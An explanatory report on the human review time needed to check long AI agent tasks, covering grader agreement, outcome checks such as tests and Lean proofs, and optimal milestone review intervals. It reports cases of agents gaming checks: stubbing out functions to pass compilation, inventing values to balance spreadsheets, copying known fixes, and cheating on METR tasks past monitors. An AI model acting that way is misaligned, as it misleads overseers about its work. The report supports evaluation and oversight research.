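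Comparing two agents' deliverables was harder. Evaluators chose the one closer to acceptable or called it a tie. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of about 0.36. Two evaluators picked opposite sides only 5.9% of the time, so in most disagreements, one of them had called a tie.

Experts comparing AI-written research reports agreed about as well. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts judge each of 5,651 pairs of reports. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.43. Kappa was higher for reports on law and regulation (0.50) than for those on the arts (0.35).

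Narrower questions can produce much better agreement. In *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (2026), experts scored single aspects of financial models that agents had built in spreadsheets, and they gave the same score 89.4% of the time (kappa 0.85). But breaking work into criteria doesn't guarantee high agreement. For *Exposía* (2026), two instructors graded student research proposals on 36 criteria. Their average agreement was 79%, with partial credit for near misses, but Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was only 0.20.

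The NeurIPS conference has twice tested whether two committees would accept the same papers. In 2014, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence had two committees separately review about 170 of the 1,678 submissions (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger repeat from 2021. The committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers (23.0%), against 35.1% expected by chance, for a kappa of about 0.35. Each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted, much as in 2014.

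Nearly half the responses from senior reviewers about split decisions described a borderline paper that could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof. On 24 papers, the two committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous. One committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Raw agreement on these flags was 96%, but kappa was only about 0.1.

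| Work | What the graders had to agree on | Raw agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval deliverables | Whether the model's or the human's is better | 71% | 0.42 at most |
| Remote Labor Index projects | Whether a client would accept the work | 94.4% | Unclear, possibly near 0 |
| Remote Labor Index projects | Which of two AI deliverables is closer to acceptable, or a tie | 56.9% | 0.36 |
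| AI-written research reports | Which of two reports is better | 71.4% | 0.43 |
| Financial models built by agents | The score for one aspect | 89.4% | 0.85 |
| Student research proposals | The score on each criterion | 79% | 0.20 |
| NeurIPS papers, 2014 | Whether to accept, decided by committee | 74.1% | 0.31 |
| NeurIPS papers, 2021 | Whether to accept, decided by committee | 77.0% | 0.35 |

### What more graders buy

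Averaging several independent scores cancels out some of the differences between graders. Reliability measures how consistent the scores are, and for a single grader it is the expected correlation with another grader's scores of the same work. If one grader has reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k graders:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.4, six graders reach 2.4 / 3, or 0.8. To find the number needed for a target reliability, rearrange the formula:

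k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

Kappa is close to reliability for two-way verdicts, so 0.4 is a reasonable guess for the reliability of grading on work like GDPval's. Six reviews of 109 minutes each take 10.9 hours, longer than the 6.7-hour average task.

The NeurIPS scores allow a rough check. The two committees' average scores correlated at 0.575 when authors first saw the reviews. If each committee had three reviewers, the formula implies a reliability of about 0.31 for one reviewer, and it would take nine reviewers to reach 0.8. If each had four, the implied reliability of one reviewer would be lower, and it would take 12.

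These calculations assume that graders' errors are independent. If all the graders overrate polished writing, averaging their scores doesn't remove that error. Suppose that 30% of the variation in single graders' scores comes from real quality, 10% from errors that all graders share, and 60% from individual differences. Two graders' scores would correlate at 0.4, since they share the real quality and the common errors, but averaging would shrink only the 60% that comes from individual differences.

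| Graders | Reliability of the average | Share of its variation due to real quality | Expert hours at 109 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 30% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% | 5.5 |
| 6 | 0.80 | 60% | 10.9 |
| 12 | 0.89 | 67% | 21.8 |

No number of graders could raise the third column above 75%, even though they would look more and more reliable.

Length may be one such shared influence. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to judge legal work that a model had been told to write at three levels of quality. In pairwise comparisons, the lawyers preferred the higher-quality version 67% of the time, but those versions also tended to be longer. The researchers then reversed which version was longer in 300 further comparisons. They estimate that about two thirds of the original preference above the 50% expected by chance was associated with length. Thorough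 legal work may need more words, but if the lawyers were favouring length itself, hiring more of them would make the ranking steadier without making it more accurate.

Shared blind spots matter even more when graders combine lists of errors than when they average scores. Three reviewers who each catch 70% of errors independently will together catch 97%. If none of them would notice a fifth of the errors, such as omissions, the same three reviewers will together catch only 80%.

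### Whether agreement falls with length

No published study appears to report inter-grader agreement by task length or deliverable size, so it isn't known whether agreement falls as work gets longer. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI deliverables become more complex, and suggest that more experienced evaluators and longer reviews could compensate, but they haven't tested this.

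Comparing studies doesn't settle whether graders agree less on longer work. Chance-corrected agreement on whole pieces of work is mostly between 0.3 and 0.45, whether the work took a few hours or several months. But the NeurIPS figures are for committees, and single reviewers would agree less. Agreement also seems to depend heavily on what graders are asked, since experts agreed far more on single aspects of a financial model than on which of two reports was better.

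Agents fail more often on long tasks, and graders agree easily about obvious failures, which could hide a decline in agreement as tasks get longer. A fair test would compare agreement on short and long deliverables of similar quality. OpenAI may already have the data to try this, because GDPval's tasks range from 30 minutes to 100 hours and each deliverable had several graders.

Even a modest decline in single-grader reliability would add many hours of review. If it fell from 0.4 on 8-hour tasks to 0.3 on 64-hour tasks, reaching a combined reliability of 0.8 would take ten graders instead of six. The extra graders would add about 0.25 to the exponent relating total review time to task length, on top of any growth in the length of each review.

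### Rubrics, adjudication and splitting the work

A detailed rubric can raise agreement by replacing one broad question with many narrow ones. If it raised single-grader reliability from 0.4 to 0.6, reaching the 0.8 target would take three graders instead of six. That would save 5.5 hours per deliverable, assuming each review still takes 109 minutes. A rubric that took ten hours to write would save more time than that over two deliverables.

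But rubrics can slow graders down. Yang and colleagues' lawyers took a median of 4.7 minutes to score a document with a rubric and 1.9 minutes to compare two documents. If a rubric made GDPval's reviews 2.5 times as long, three graders would take 13.6 hours in total, more than six graders would take without one. The lawyers' rubrics were also worse at identifying the better work, ranking the higher-quality version first only 54% of the time, with ties counted as half. When two versions were compared on a single criterion, they got the same score about three quarters of the time. Different rubrics might have done better, and rubrics at least show why work scored badly.

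Experts who agree on a rubric may also still disagree when they grade work with it. *PRBench* (2025) reports that experts agreed 93.9% of the time on whether its criteria were justified, but they weren't using the criteria to grade answers.

A rubric can save time by starting with a check for unusable work. *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on financial models that took experts an average of 18.3 hours to build. Its rubrics have up to 140 criteria, but graders first check for faults such as data from the wrong year or a spreadsheet with no formulas. Grading ten of these tasks still took over 50 expert hours. An AI judge's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.62 when it had the rubric and 0.20 when it had only a rough scoring guide. The judge consistently scored AI work too generously.

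Adjudication saves time by using a third grader only when the first two disagree. If the first two agree with probability p, each deliverable needs an average of 3 − p graders. For a two-way verdict, the result is always the same as a majority of three, because a third grader can't outvote two who agree. The research-report study used three experts for every pair, and adjudication would have saved about 4,000 of its roughly 17,000 judgements.

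Discussion can also settle disagreements, but it may make graders agree only with others in their own group. At NeurIPS, the correlation between the two committees' average scores rose only from 0.575 to 0.586 after author responses and discussion.

Splitting a long deliverable among graders gets it checked sooner but takes more hours in total. Suppose the background takes an hour to learn and the whole deliverable takes eight hours to check. One grader needs nine hours. Four graders who each check a quarter can finish in three hours, but they work 12 hours in total because each has to learn the background. Shorter sessions may reduce fatigue, but each part still gets only one grader's judgement, so differences between graders don't average out.

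Splitting a deliverable among graders also makes it harder to find errors that involve more than one part. A 40-page report has 780 pairs of pages. If four graders take ten pages each, no grader reads both pages in 600 of those pairs. Krumdick and colleagues found agents inserting implausible, made-up values to make balance sheets balance. A grader who saw only the totals might pass such a balance sheet, while one who traced the values back to the rest of the financial model could find the problem.

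A fifth person could check the connections between the parts. If that person spent an hour learning the background and three hours checking, the total would rise to 16 hours, compared with nine for one person reading everything.

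## Which long tasks can be checked by their outcome and which must be read

An outcome check can show whether some long tasks succeeded, without a panel of graders. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 could take several minutes by hand, but confirming that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes seconds. The checker can skip the failed candidates, of which there may be dozens. Long tasks tend to involve many failed attempts, so an outcome check can save more time on them than on short ones.

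An outcome check can replace most of the reading if four conditions hold:

- Someone can state the goal before the work starts. A program can measure whether code runs twice as fast. It can't measure whether an agent has correctly explained a fall in sales, because nobody knows beforehand what the right explanation is.
- The check covers everything that matters. Code can run twice as fast and give wrong answers.
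- The result arrives soon enough to act on. A forecast of sea levels in 2056 has a clear outcome, but not one that helps anybody decide this year whether to trust it.
- The worker can't pass without doing the task. An agent that can edit the timer doesn't need to speed up the code.

The check itself can take a lot of expert time to build. Like a rubric, it costs less per use when it serves many pieces of work. If experts spend V hours writing and testing it, and it then serves N pieces of work, the cost is:

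expert hours per piece of work = V / N + U

Here U is the time people spend on whatever the check leaves out.

### Half a million lines in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a project that met these conditions unusually well. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript code. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, excluding comments. Up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude worked at once under his supervision, and he merged the result into the main codebase after 11 days.

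The goal was easy to state because the new version had to do what the old one did. Bun already had a large test suite written in a third language, TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made about 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the port once the whole suite passed on all six platforms, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted a test.

The agents did get around a weaker check. When Sumner asked them to get the code to compile, they replaced some of the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. He changed their instructions, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

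Sumner still read a good deal. Before the port began, he spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig into Rust, then read the guide that Claude wrote. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and looked for problems. When he found one, he usually changed the process that had produced the code instead of fixing the code by hand. Two AI reviewers also examined every change, and he checked that they were catching real differences between the Zig and Rust versions. He compared much of the code side by side himself and confirmed that the tests were actually running.

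Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year, or roughly 6,000 hours, to rewrite Bun in Rust. That could be low, because rewrites often overrun. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate can turn into 18 months or more. If Sumner worked 12 hours a day for all 11 days, he spent 132 hours on supervision and review, about 2% of the estimated task length. The port added just over a million lines. One person reading them at 500 lines an hour would have needed about 2,000 hours, or a third of the estimated task length.

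The 132 hours don't include the years spent on the test suite or the checking that continued after the merge. The port also introduced 19 known regressions, which are things that used to work and no longer did. In one, Rust removed a line of code that Zig had kept in the release version, although the debugging version worked. In another, a placeholder number cut the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded. More than a million checks didn't catch either error.

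Sumner's account isn't independent, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an Anthropic model before its release. But there is some outside evidence that Anthropic trusts the port. Willison (2026) found the version number of a then-unreleased version of Bun in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which fits Sumner's claim that Claude Code now runs on the Rust version.

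A single project can't show how supervision time grows with the size of a codebase. Running the tests on twice as much code might not take Sumner any longer, but he would probably have more failures and more agent output to look into.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has an even stricter check in Lean, a programming language in which the author of a proof writes out the theorem and every step of the argument. A computer then confirms that each step follows. A person who trusts Lean has no more to read for a 300-page proof than for a three-page proof of the same theorem.

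On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families, each of which can contain a main result, supporting arguments and alternative proofs. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

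Somebody still has to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. *AI for Mathematics*, a digest of the field, calls this check "semantic review". Lean checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written. If a theorem's assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. Ordinary symbols can also have unexpected meanings. For the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0, so a formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in Lean.

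The reviewer has to read the theorem's statement and every new definition it depends on. That may be a few lines if the theorem uses only standard definitions from Lean's shared library, which other mathematicians have already examined. A theorem about a newly invented kind of object may need pages of new definitions. Review time therefore depends on the length of the statement and its new definitions, so a long proof of a simple statement can be quick to review.

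The reviewer must also check that the proof is complete, because Lean lets authors leave a step unproved by writing "sorry" in its place. A computer can count these gaps and list any extra assumptions the proof relies on, so this check takes a person very little time. In August 2026, OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. People prepared the manuscripts with a model's help, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reports that the manuscript ran to 249 pages and that the Lean files contained no "sorry".

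Lean can't check whether a result is new or interesting. A reviewer needs to know the literature to judge that, however short the formal statement is.

The manuscripts without a Lean version need much more reading. OpenAI acknowledges that some of them could contain errors. Techno-Science reports that the day after publication, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others. Lean is good at catching sign errors because a step with the wrong sign usually doesn't follow from the one before.

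Experts often take months or years to accept a major result, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Much of that time is spent waiting, so it doesn't convert directly into hours of work. If each of the 372 families has one main result, about 216 of those results have no Lean version. At an assumed 100 expert hours each, checking them would take 21,600 hours, or about 11 years of full-time work. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI plans to add more Lean versions, which would reduce the hours needed.

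The shortage of people to read proofs was already a concern when AI models could do much less. In 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao said of long competition proofs, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those" (quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*). He was talking about training models, which requires grading a very large number of attempts.

### Code that passes the tests and still needs work

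Most software has weaker tests than Bun, and most changes to software have to do more than preserve existing behavior. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compares test results with a full manual review. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours on each task. METR scored the agent's code with tests that the maintainers had written for their own solutions and that the agent hadn't seen.

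The agent's code passed the tests 38% of the time. METR staff then read 15 of its solutions, one per task, and judged that none was fit to merge as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one didn't correctly implement the main function.

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each of the four solutions that had passed, about a third of the time the original tasks took. These are rough guesses by people who hadn't written the original code, and the sample is tiny. Still, a maintainer could learn very little from a quick test about how much work these four solutions needed.

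The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used real maintainers and many more patches. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a codebase.) SWE-bench Verified takes its problems from public software projects and scores each patch with tests. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, nearly all of which had passed the tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell them which patches were which.

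The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so some of their rejections of AI patches must also reflect personal taste or changing standards. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, but the models still scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with tests. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half the patches that pass the tests. Some of the rejected patches were just untidy, but others broke different parts of the code or didn't fix the problem.

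The measured time horizon depended heavily on how the work was judged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. METR warns that these estimates are less stable than its usual ones because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise the patch after getting comments. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may write tidier code.

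These patches were small (the human versions changed about 17 lines on average), so a maintainer could read an entire patch in a few minutes. A maintainer reviewing a 5,000-line patch would be more tempted to trust the tests and would have more trouble finding problems the tests had missed.

METR also asked the maintainers to record how long each review took and how long they would have needed to write the patch themselves. Those times would give a review ratio for each patch, but METR's post doesn't include them.

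### When the tests are wrong

Tests can also fail good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model hadn't solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they found.

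The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set, for instance, checked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the instructions. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that nobody had asked for. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a patch that fixed three.

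OpenAI picked hard problems, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If all the problems it didn't pick were sound, the faulty ones would make up 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the share at 5% to 10%.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in July after auditing that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the second audit. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34% of the benchmark. AI agents also investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 broken (27%). *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the full set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

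Other tests in Pro checked too little and let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the process led by AI agents. For someone relying on tests to accept work, this fault is more dangerous than an overly strict test because it gives no sign of a problem that would prompt somebody to look at the code.

Checking the tests took a lot of expert work. To create SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts independently review each of 1,699 problems, for a total of 5,097 reviews, and its two later audits added at least 828 and 1,430 more. A benchmark can spread that effort over thousands of attempts by many models, but a company writing tests for one project can't, and it will probably find the faults in its tests only when something goes wrong.

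### Passing without doing the task

Even a correct test can mislead if the agent finds the answer. SWE-bench tasks come from public projects, so the original fix is often online or in the project's saved history. METR's 2025 study excluded several runs in which the agent had found the human solution on GitHub. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, reports a larger check by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. In that check, 63% of Claude Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor blocked access to the history and restricted the internet, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

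The score fell by much less than 63%, so the model could evidently solve many of those problems without looking up the answer. But the tests couldn't distinguish a solution the model had worked out from one it had copied. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro because of copying like this.

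METR's June 2026 result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme case. The model's 50% time horizon is 11.3 hours if METR counts the runs in which the model cheated as failures, and over 270 hours if it counts them as successes. Another way of scoring those runs gives about 71 hours. Someone who relied on the tests alone would have got the highest figure, because the tests count a cheating run that passes as a success.

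The two higher figures are far above the roughly 16 hours that METR's tasks can measure reliably, so they aren't good estimates of what the model can do. But they show how much the result depends on someone inspecting the runs. If METR ran the model eight times on each of the 228 tasks in its suite and half the runs passed, someone would have to inspect 912 passes. At half an hour each, roughly what Deshpande and colleagues' annotators took to mark the errors in a web-search run, that would take 456 hours. METR's automated monitors for cheating can narrow down what people have to read, but any cheating the monitors miss still counts as success.

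Inspecting a random sample takes less time than inspecting every run. If 5% of passing runs involve cheating, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Finding one would reveal the problem but wouldn't identify the other affected runs. The number of runs to sample doesn't depend on task length, but longer tasks usually leave longer records, so each run is likely to take longer to inspect.

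### Sorting common long tasks

The table sorts common long tasks by how much of a reviewer's work an outcome check can replace. The categories are judgements based on the four conditions, and a badly designed check would replace less of the work on any task than the table shows.

| Task | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proof written in Lean | Cheap check | A computer checks every step, and a person reads the statement and its definitions |
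| Port of a program that has thorough tests | Cheap check | The old version defines the right behaviour, and the same tests run on both versions |
| Optimisation, such as making code faster | Cheap check | Measuring speed and correctness on inputs the agent hasn't seen shows whether it worked |
| Refactoring, or reorganising code without changing what it does | Partial check | Tests can show that the behaviour is the same, but not that the code is easier to maintain |
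| Forecasting | Partial check | The outcome is clear but may come too late, and one outcome says little about the forecaster |
| Proof written in ordinary prose | Must be read | An expert has to follow each step and supply the ones the author left out |
| Market analysis | Must be read | A program can check the arithmetic, but the conclusions depend on judgement, and later sales have many causes |
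| Legal memo | Must be read | A program can confirm that a cited case exists, but not that it supports the argument, and a court may never rule on the question |
| Research paper | Must be read | Rerunning the code can reproduce the numbers, but not show that the experiment answers the question |

The original authors reviewed two papers for Kirgis and colleagues, and both papers had faults of the kind in the last row. A task's category should also affect the growth exponent, since a quick check leaves little reading to grow with the length of the task.

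Forecasts are much easier to judge in bulk. If an agent gives an event an 80% chance and it doesn't happen, the forecast may still have been reasonable. But if the agent makes 50 such forecasts about unrelated events and only 30 come true, the 80% was almost certainly too high, because a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than 1% of the time. A client could check this track record in minutes without reading the agent's reasoning, but only after the events had resolved, and the record might not apply to a new subject.

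When work must be read, a reviewer can run several agents on the same task and use their disagreements to find places worth checking, but agreement isn't a good reason to skip the rest. In *VeriHarness*, Claude Opus 4.8 attempted banking, law and consulting tasks ten times each. Of the values that all ten attempts agreed on, 34% were wrong. Where the attempts disagreed, the most common answer was right only 47% of the time, although at least one attempt had the right answer in 74% of cases.

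Clients can sometimes change what they ask for so that more of a task can be checked by its outcome. A company considering a new market could ask for a forecast of next quarter's sales in each region alongside the usual report, then compare the forecast with actual sales before committing more money. Someone would still have to read the argument for entering the market.

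## Reviewing at milestones instead of only at the end

When a long task has no good outcome check, the reviewer can check the work at set milestones, while the agent can still change course, instead of waiting for the finished deliverable. An error in the first hour of a 40-hour task then spoils a few hours of work instead of nearly all 40.

### Forms of review during a task

The earliest review happens before the agent starts, when the reviewer reads its plan and decides whether it should go ahead or change something. A plan is short, so this takes little time, but the agent may not follow it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites evidence that experienced developers treat a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. Some agents show a plan without asking for approval, such as one described in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025)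 that starts work straight away.

With reviews at fixed intervals, such as every five hours of task length, the reviewer looks at whatever exists at that point and decides whether the agent should continue, change direction or go back to an earlier version. Fixed intervals are easy to schedule, but the reviewer may get half a function or an analysis with no conclusion.

A review at a natural milestone avoids that problem because one part of the work is complete. In a market analysis, the reviewer might check whether the cleaned sales data are sound enough for a forecast before the agent builds one. For agents that take actions, Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all its changes at once, so the reviewer can judge related actions together.

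In a sampling audit, the reviewer checks a random selection of parts and decides whether the rest is probably acceptable. Sampling is the only one of these methods that reduces how much finished work a person has to read. It suits work made of many similar parts, such as transactions or factual claims, better than one long argument. It also works poorly when errors are rare. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of 1,000 items that contain 20 defects. A random sample of 100 items would typically include only two defects, and has a 12% chance of including none. If the auditor misses one of the two, the measured detection rate drops by 50 percentage points, so a sample this small is a poor measure of the auditor's accuracy.

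Finally, the agent can stop and ask when it is unsure. The reviewer then only has to answer a question, perhaps by choosing from some options. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted the reasons its coding tool, Claude Code, paused during tasks. In 35% of cases it offered the user a choice of approaches, in 13% it asked about a vague request, and in 11% it wanted approval for an action. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But an agent that is confidently wrong won't stop to ask, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists as an open question how an agent can reliably know when to ask.

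*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes plan review, warnings about irreversible actions and mid-task redirection as complementary tools, which operators choose based on task length and stakes.

### The best interval between reviews

Reviewing more often means less wasted work but more interruptions. Let τ be the task length between reviews, in hours. Each review includes a fixed amount of time, c, for breaking off other work and remembering what the agent was doing, which participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study found hard. This fixed time averages c/τ per hour of task length.

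Suppose the agent makes serious errors at a constant rate of λ per hour, and everything it does after an error is wasted until the next review. An error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the interval, so on average it wastes half of it, or τ/2 hours. If each wasted hour costs v, errors cost λvτ/2 per hour of task length. The total is:

cost per hour of task = c/τ + λvτ/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its derivative with respect to τ is zero:

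−c/τ² + λv/2 = 0

τ* = √(2c / (λv))

Suppose the fixed part of a review takes 20 minutes of an expert's time at $150 an hour, so c is $50. The agent makes one serious error per 50 hours, so λ is 0.02, and each wasted hour costs $50 in computing and delay. The best interval is √(100 / 1), or 10 hours.

| Interval between reviews | Fixed review cost per hour of task | Wasted work per hour of task | Total |
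|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 hours | $20.00 | $1.25 | $21.25 |
| 5 hours | $10.00 | $2.50 | $12.50 |
| 10 hours | $5.00 | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| 20 hours | $2.50 | $10.00 | $12.50 |
| 40 hours | $1.25 | $20.00 | $21.25 |

An estimate of λ that is wrong by a factor of four changes the interval by a factor of two. An interval half or twice as long as the best one raises the overhead by only 25%, so rough estimates are good enough.

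The formula is an approximation that assumes errors are rare, so it is less accurate at the longest intervals in the table, where an agent could easily make a second error before anyone finds the first. If waste is counted only from the first error, an agent whose 40-hour task gets a single review at the end wastes about 12 hours on average. With a review every 10 hours, it wastes a little under four. The three extra reviews take an hour of expert time, plus any extra reading.

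The formula also assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If each review has a 70% chance of catching any existing error, including one missed earlier, the average error wastes more work, and the best interval between reviews falls from 10 hours to 7.3. A less reliable reviewer should therefore review more often.

### Why milestones don't reduce reading

The reviewer still has to read all the work when reviewing at milestones. If reading and checking takes six minutes per hour of task length, a 40-hour task takes four hours to review, whether in one sitting or four. Total reading time is the same whatever the interval between reviews, so it does not appear in the formula for τ*. The main exception is that an early review can catch an error before the agent builds on it, which saves the reviewer from reading the work that would have followed.

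Total review time grows linearly with task length if the agent and the interval between reviews stay the same. In the example, four reviews of a 40-hour task take 5 hours 20 minutes, including the fixed time for each review, and eight reviews of an 80-hour task take 10 hours 40 minutes. A single final review would take less time (4 hours 20 minutes and 8 hours 20 minutes, respectively), but milestone reviews reduce wasted work.

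Agents that make fewer errors need less frequent review. If an agent's error rate falls to a quarter, the best interval between reviews doubles. A task four times as long then needs only twice as many reviews, although the reviewer still has four times as much work to read.

The best interval between reviews is also longer when agent labour is cheap. If a wasted hour costs $12.50 instead of $50, the best interval is 20 hours, because having the agent redo the work is cheaper than interrupting an expert. If an expert has to redo the work at $200 an hour, the best interval is five hours.

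Redoing the work can't reverse the harm from some errors, such as sending a payment to the wrong account. Actions that risk such harm need approval beforehand, however often the work is reviewed. These approvals may not take much time, since Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public API (which developers use to build on its models) are irreversible.

### Setting the interval by reliability

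A team may prefer to choose an interval that keeps the chance of an error below some limit. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, gives a formula for this. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that k steps in a row all succeed is p^k. To keep that chance at R or above:

p^k ≥ R

k ≤ log R / log p

The inequality changes direction because log p is negative. Liang rounds the result down to a whole number of steps. With p at 0.99 and R at 0.8, log R / log p is 22.2, so the reviewer should check the work every 22 steps. Without reviews, a 100-step task would succeed only 36.6% of the time.

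The interval is only 4 steps when p is 0.95, and 223 when p is 0.999. Each tenfold cut in the error rate, 1 − p, lengthens it about tenfold. Liang writes that the frequency of reviews falls "only logarithmically" as agents improve, but his formula implies a much faster fall. He is right that, for any given p and R, the number of reviews is proportional to the number of steps.

R is the chance that the reviewer finds nothing to correct at a review. The quality of the final work also depends on the detection rate. Suppose the reviewer checks every 22 steps and at the end, and catches and fixes 70% of the stretches that contain an error. The final work on a 100-step task is then correct about 76% of the time.

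This formula leaves out the cost of a review, so its interval grows faster than the lowest-cost interval as agents improve. Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes Liang's interval about ten times as long, but makes the lowest-cost interval only about three times as long.

### Where errors enter long runs

Liang's formula assumes that an error in one step doesn't make errors in later steps more likely. For *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an AI model read the records of 95 failed runs by teams of agents and traced each failure to the earliest error that led to it. In 74 of those runs, the agents kept and reused a faulty plan or belief, so their later errors weren't independent of the first.

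The earliest error came a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before the failure became visible was 67% of the run's length. A reviewer who waits for visible trouble would therefore often be too late to save most of the work.

The early steps seem to have been riskier than later ones, which is a reason to concentrate reviews near the start. The median of 18% doesn't show this by itself, because the first error in a failed run tends to come early even when errors are equally likely at every step. An agent that made errors at a steady rate, averaging 3.7 per run, would have the same median. But more than nine in ten of its failed runs would contain at least two errors, and the AI annotator recorded a second, independent error that contributed to the failure in at most 34 of the 95 runs.

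Going back to an earlier point often wouldn't have helped. The annotator judged that restoring the agents to their state just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a rule about when to stop, so the agents would probably have repeated it. The interval formula counts only the work wasted since the error, which makes sense only if the reviewer also fixes the cause of the error.

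According to the annotator, agreeing on the task's requirements and limits at the start would have addressed the error in 67% of runs, and human review in only 33%. An independent checker that read the evidence the agents ignored would have addressed it in 74%. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. A reviewer at a milestone might therefore do better to look for contradictions in the record than to follow the agent's reasoning from the beginning.

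These percentages are based on an AI model's output about what would have worked, and nobody reran the agents to check. Most of the runs were also short. The median length for 59 of them was nine steps, so 18% of the way through is about the second step. Errors may occur later in runs that last several hours.

### Judging a book piece by piece

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tested reviewing work in pieces in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People gave feedback on individual steps by comparing a summary with the text it came from, without having to read the book.

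At 250 words a minute, a 100,000-word novel takes nearly seven hours to read, while a 500-word passage takes two minutes. People could give the model feedback on many books in the time it would take to read one. The saving depends on judging only some of the pieces. A reviewer who checked the summaries of all 200 passages would still spend nearly seven hours reading, and would then have to check the higher-level summaries.

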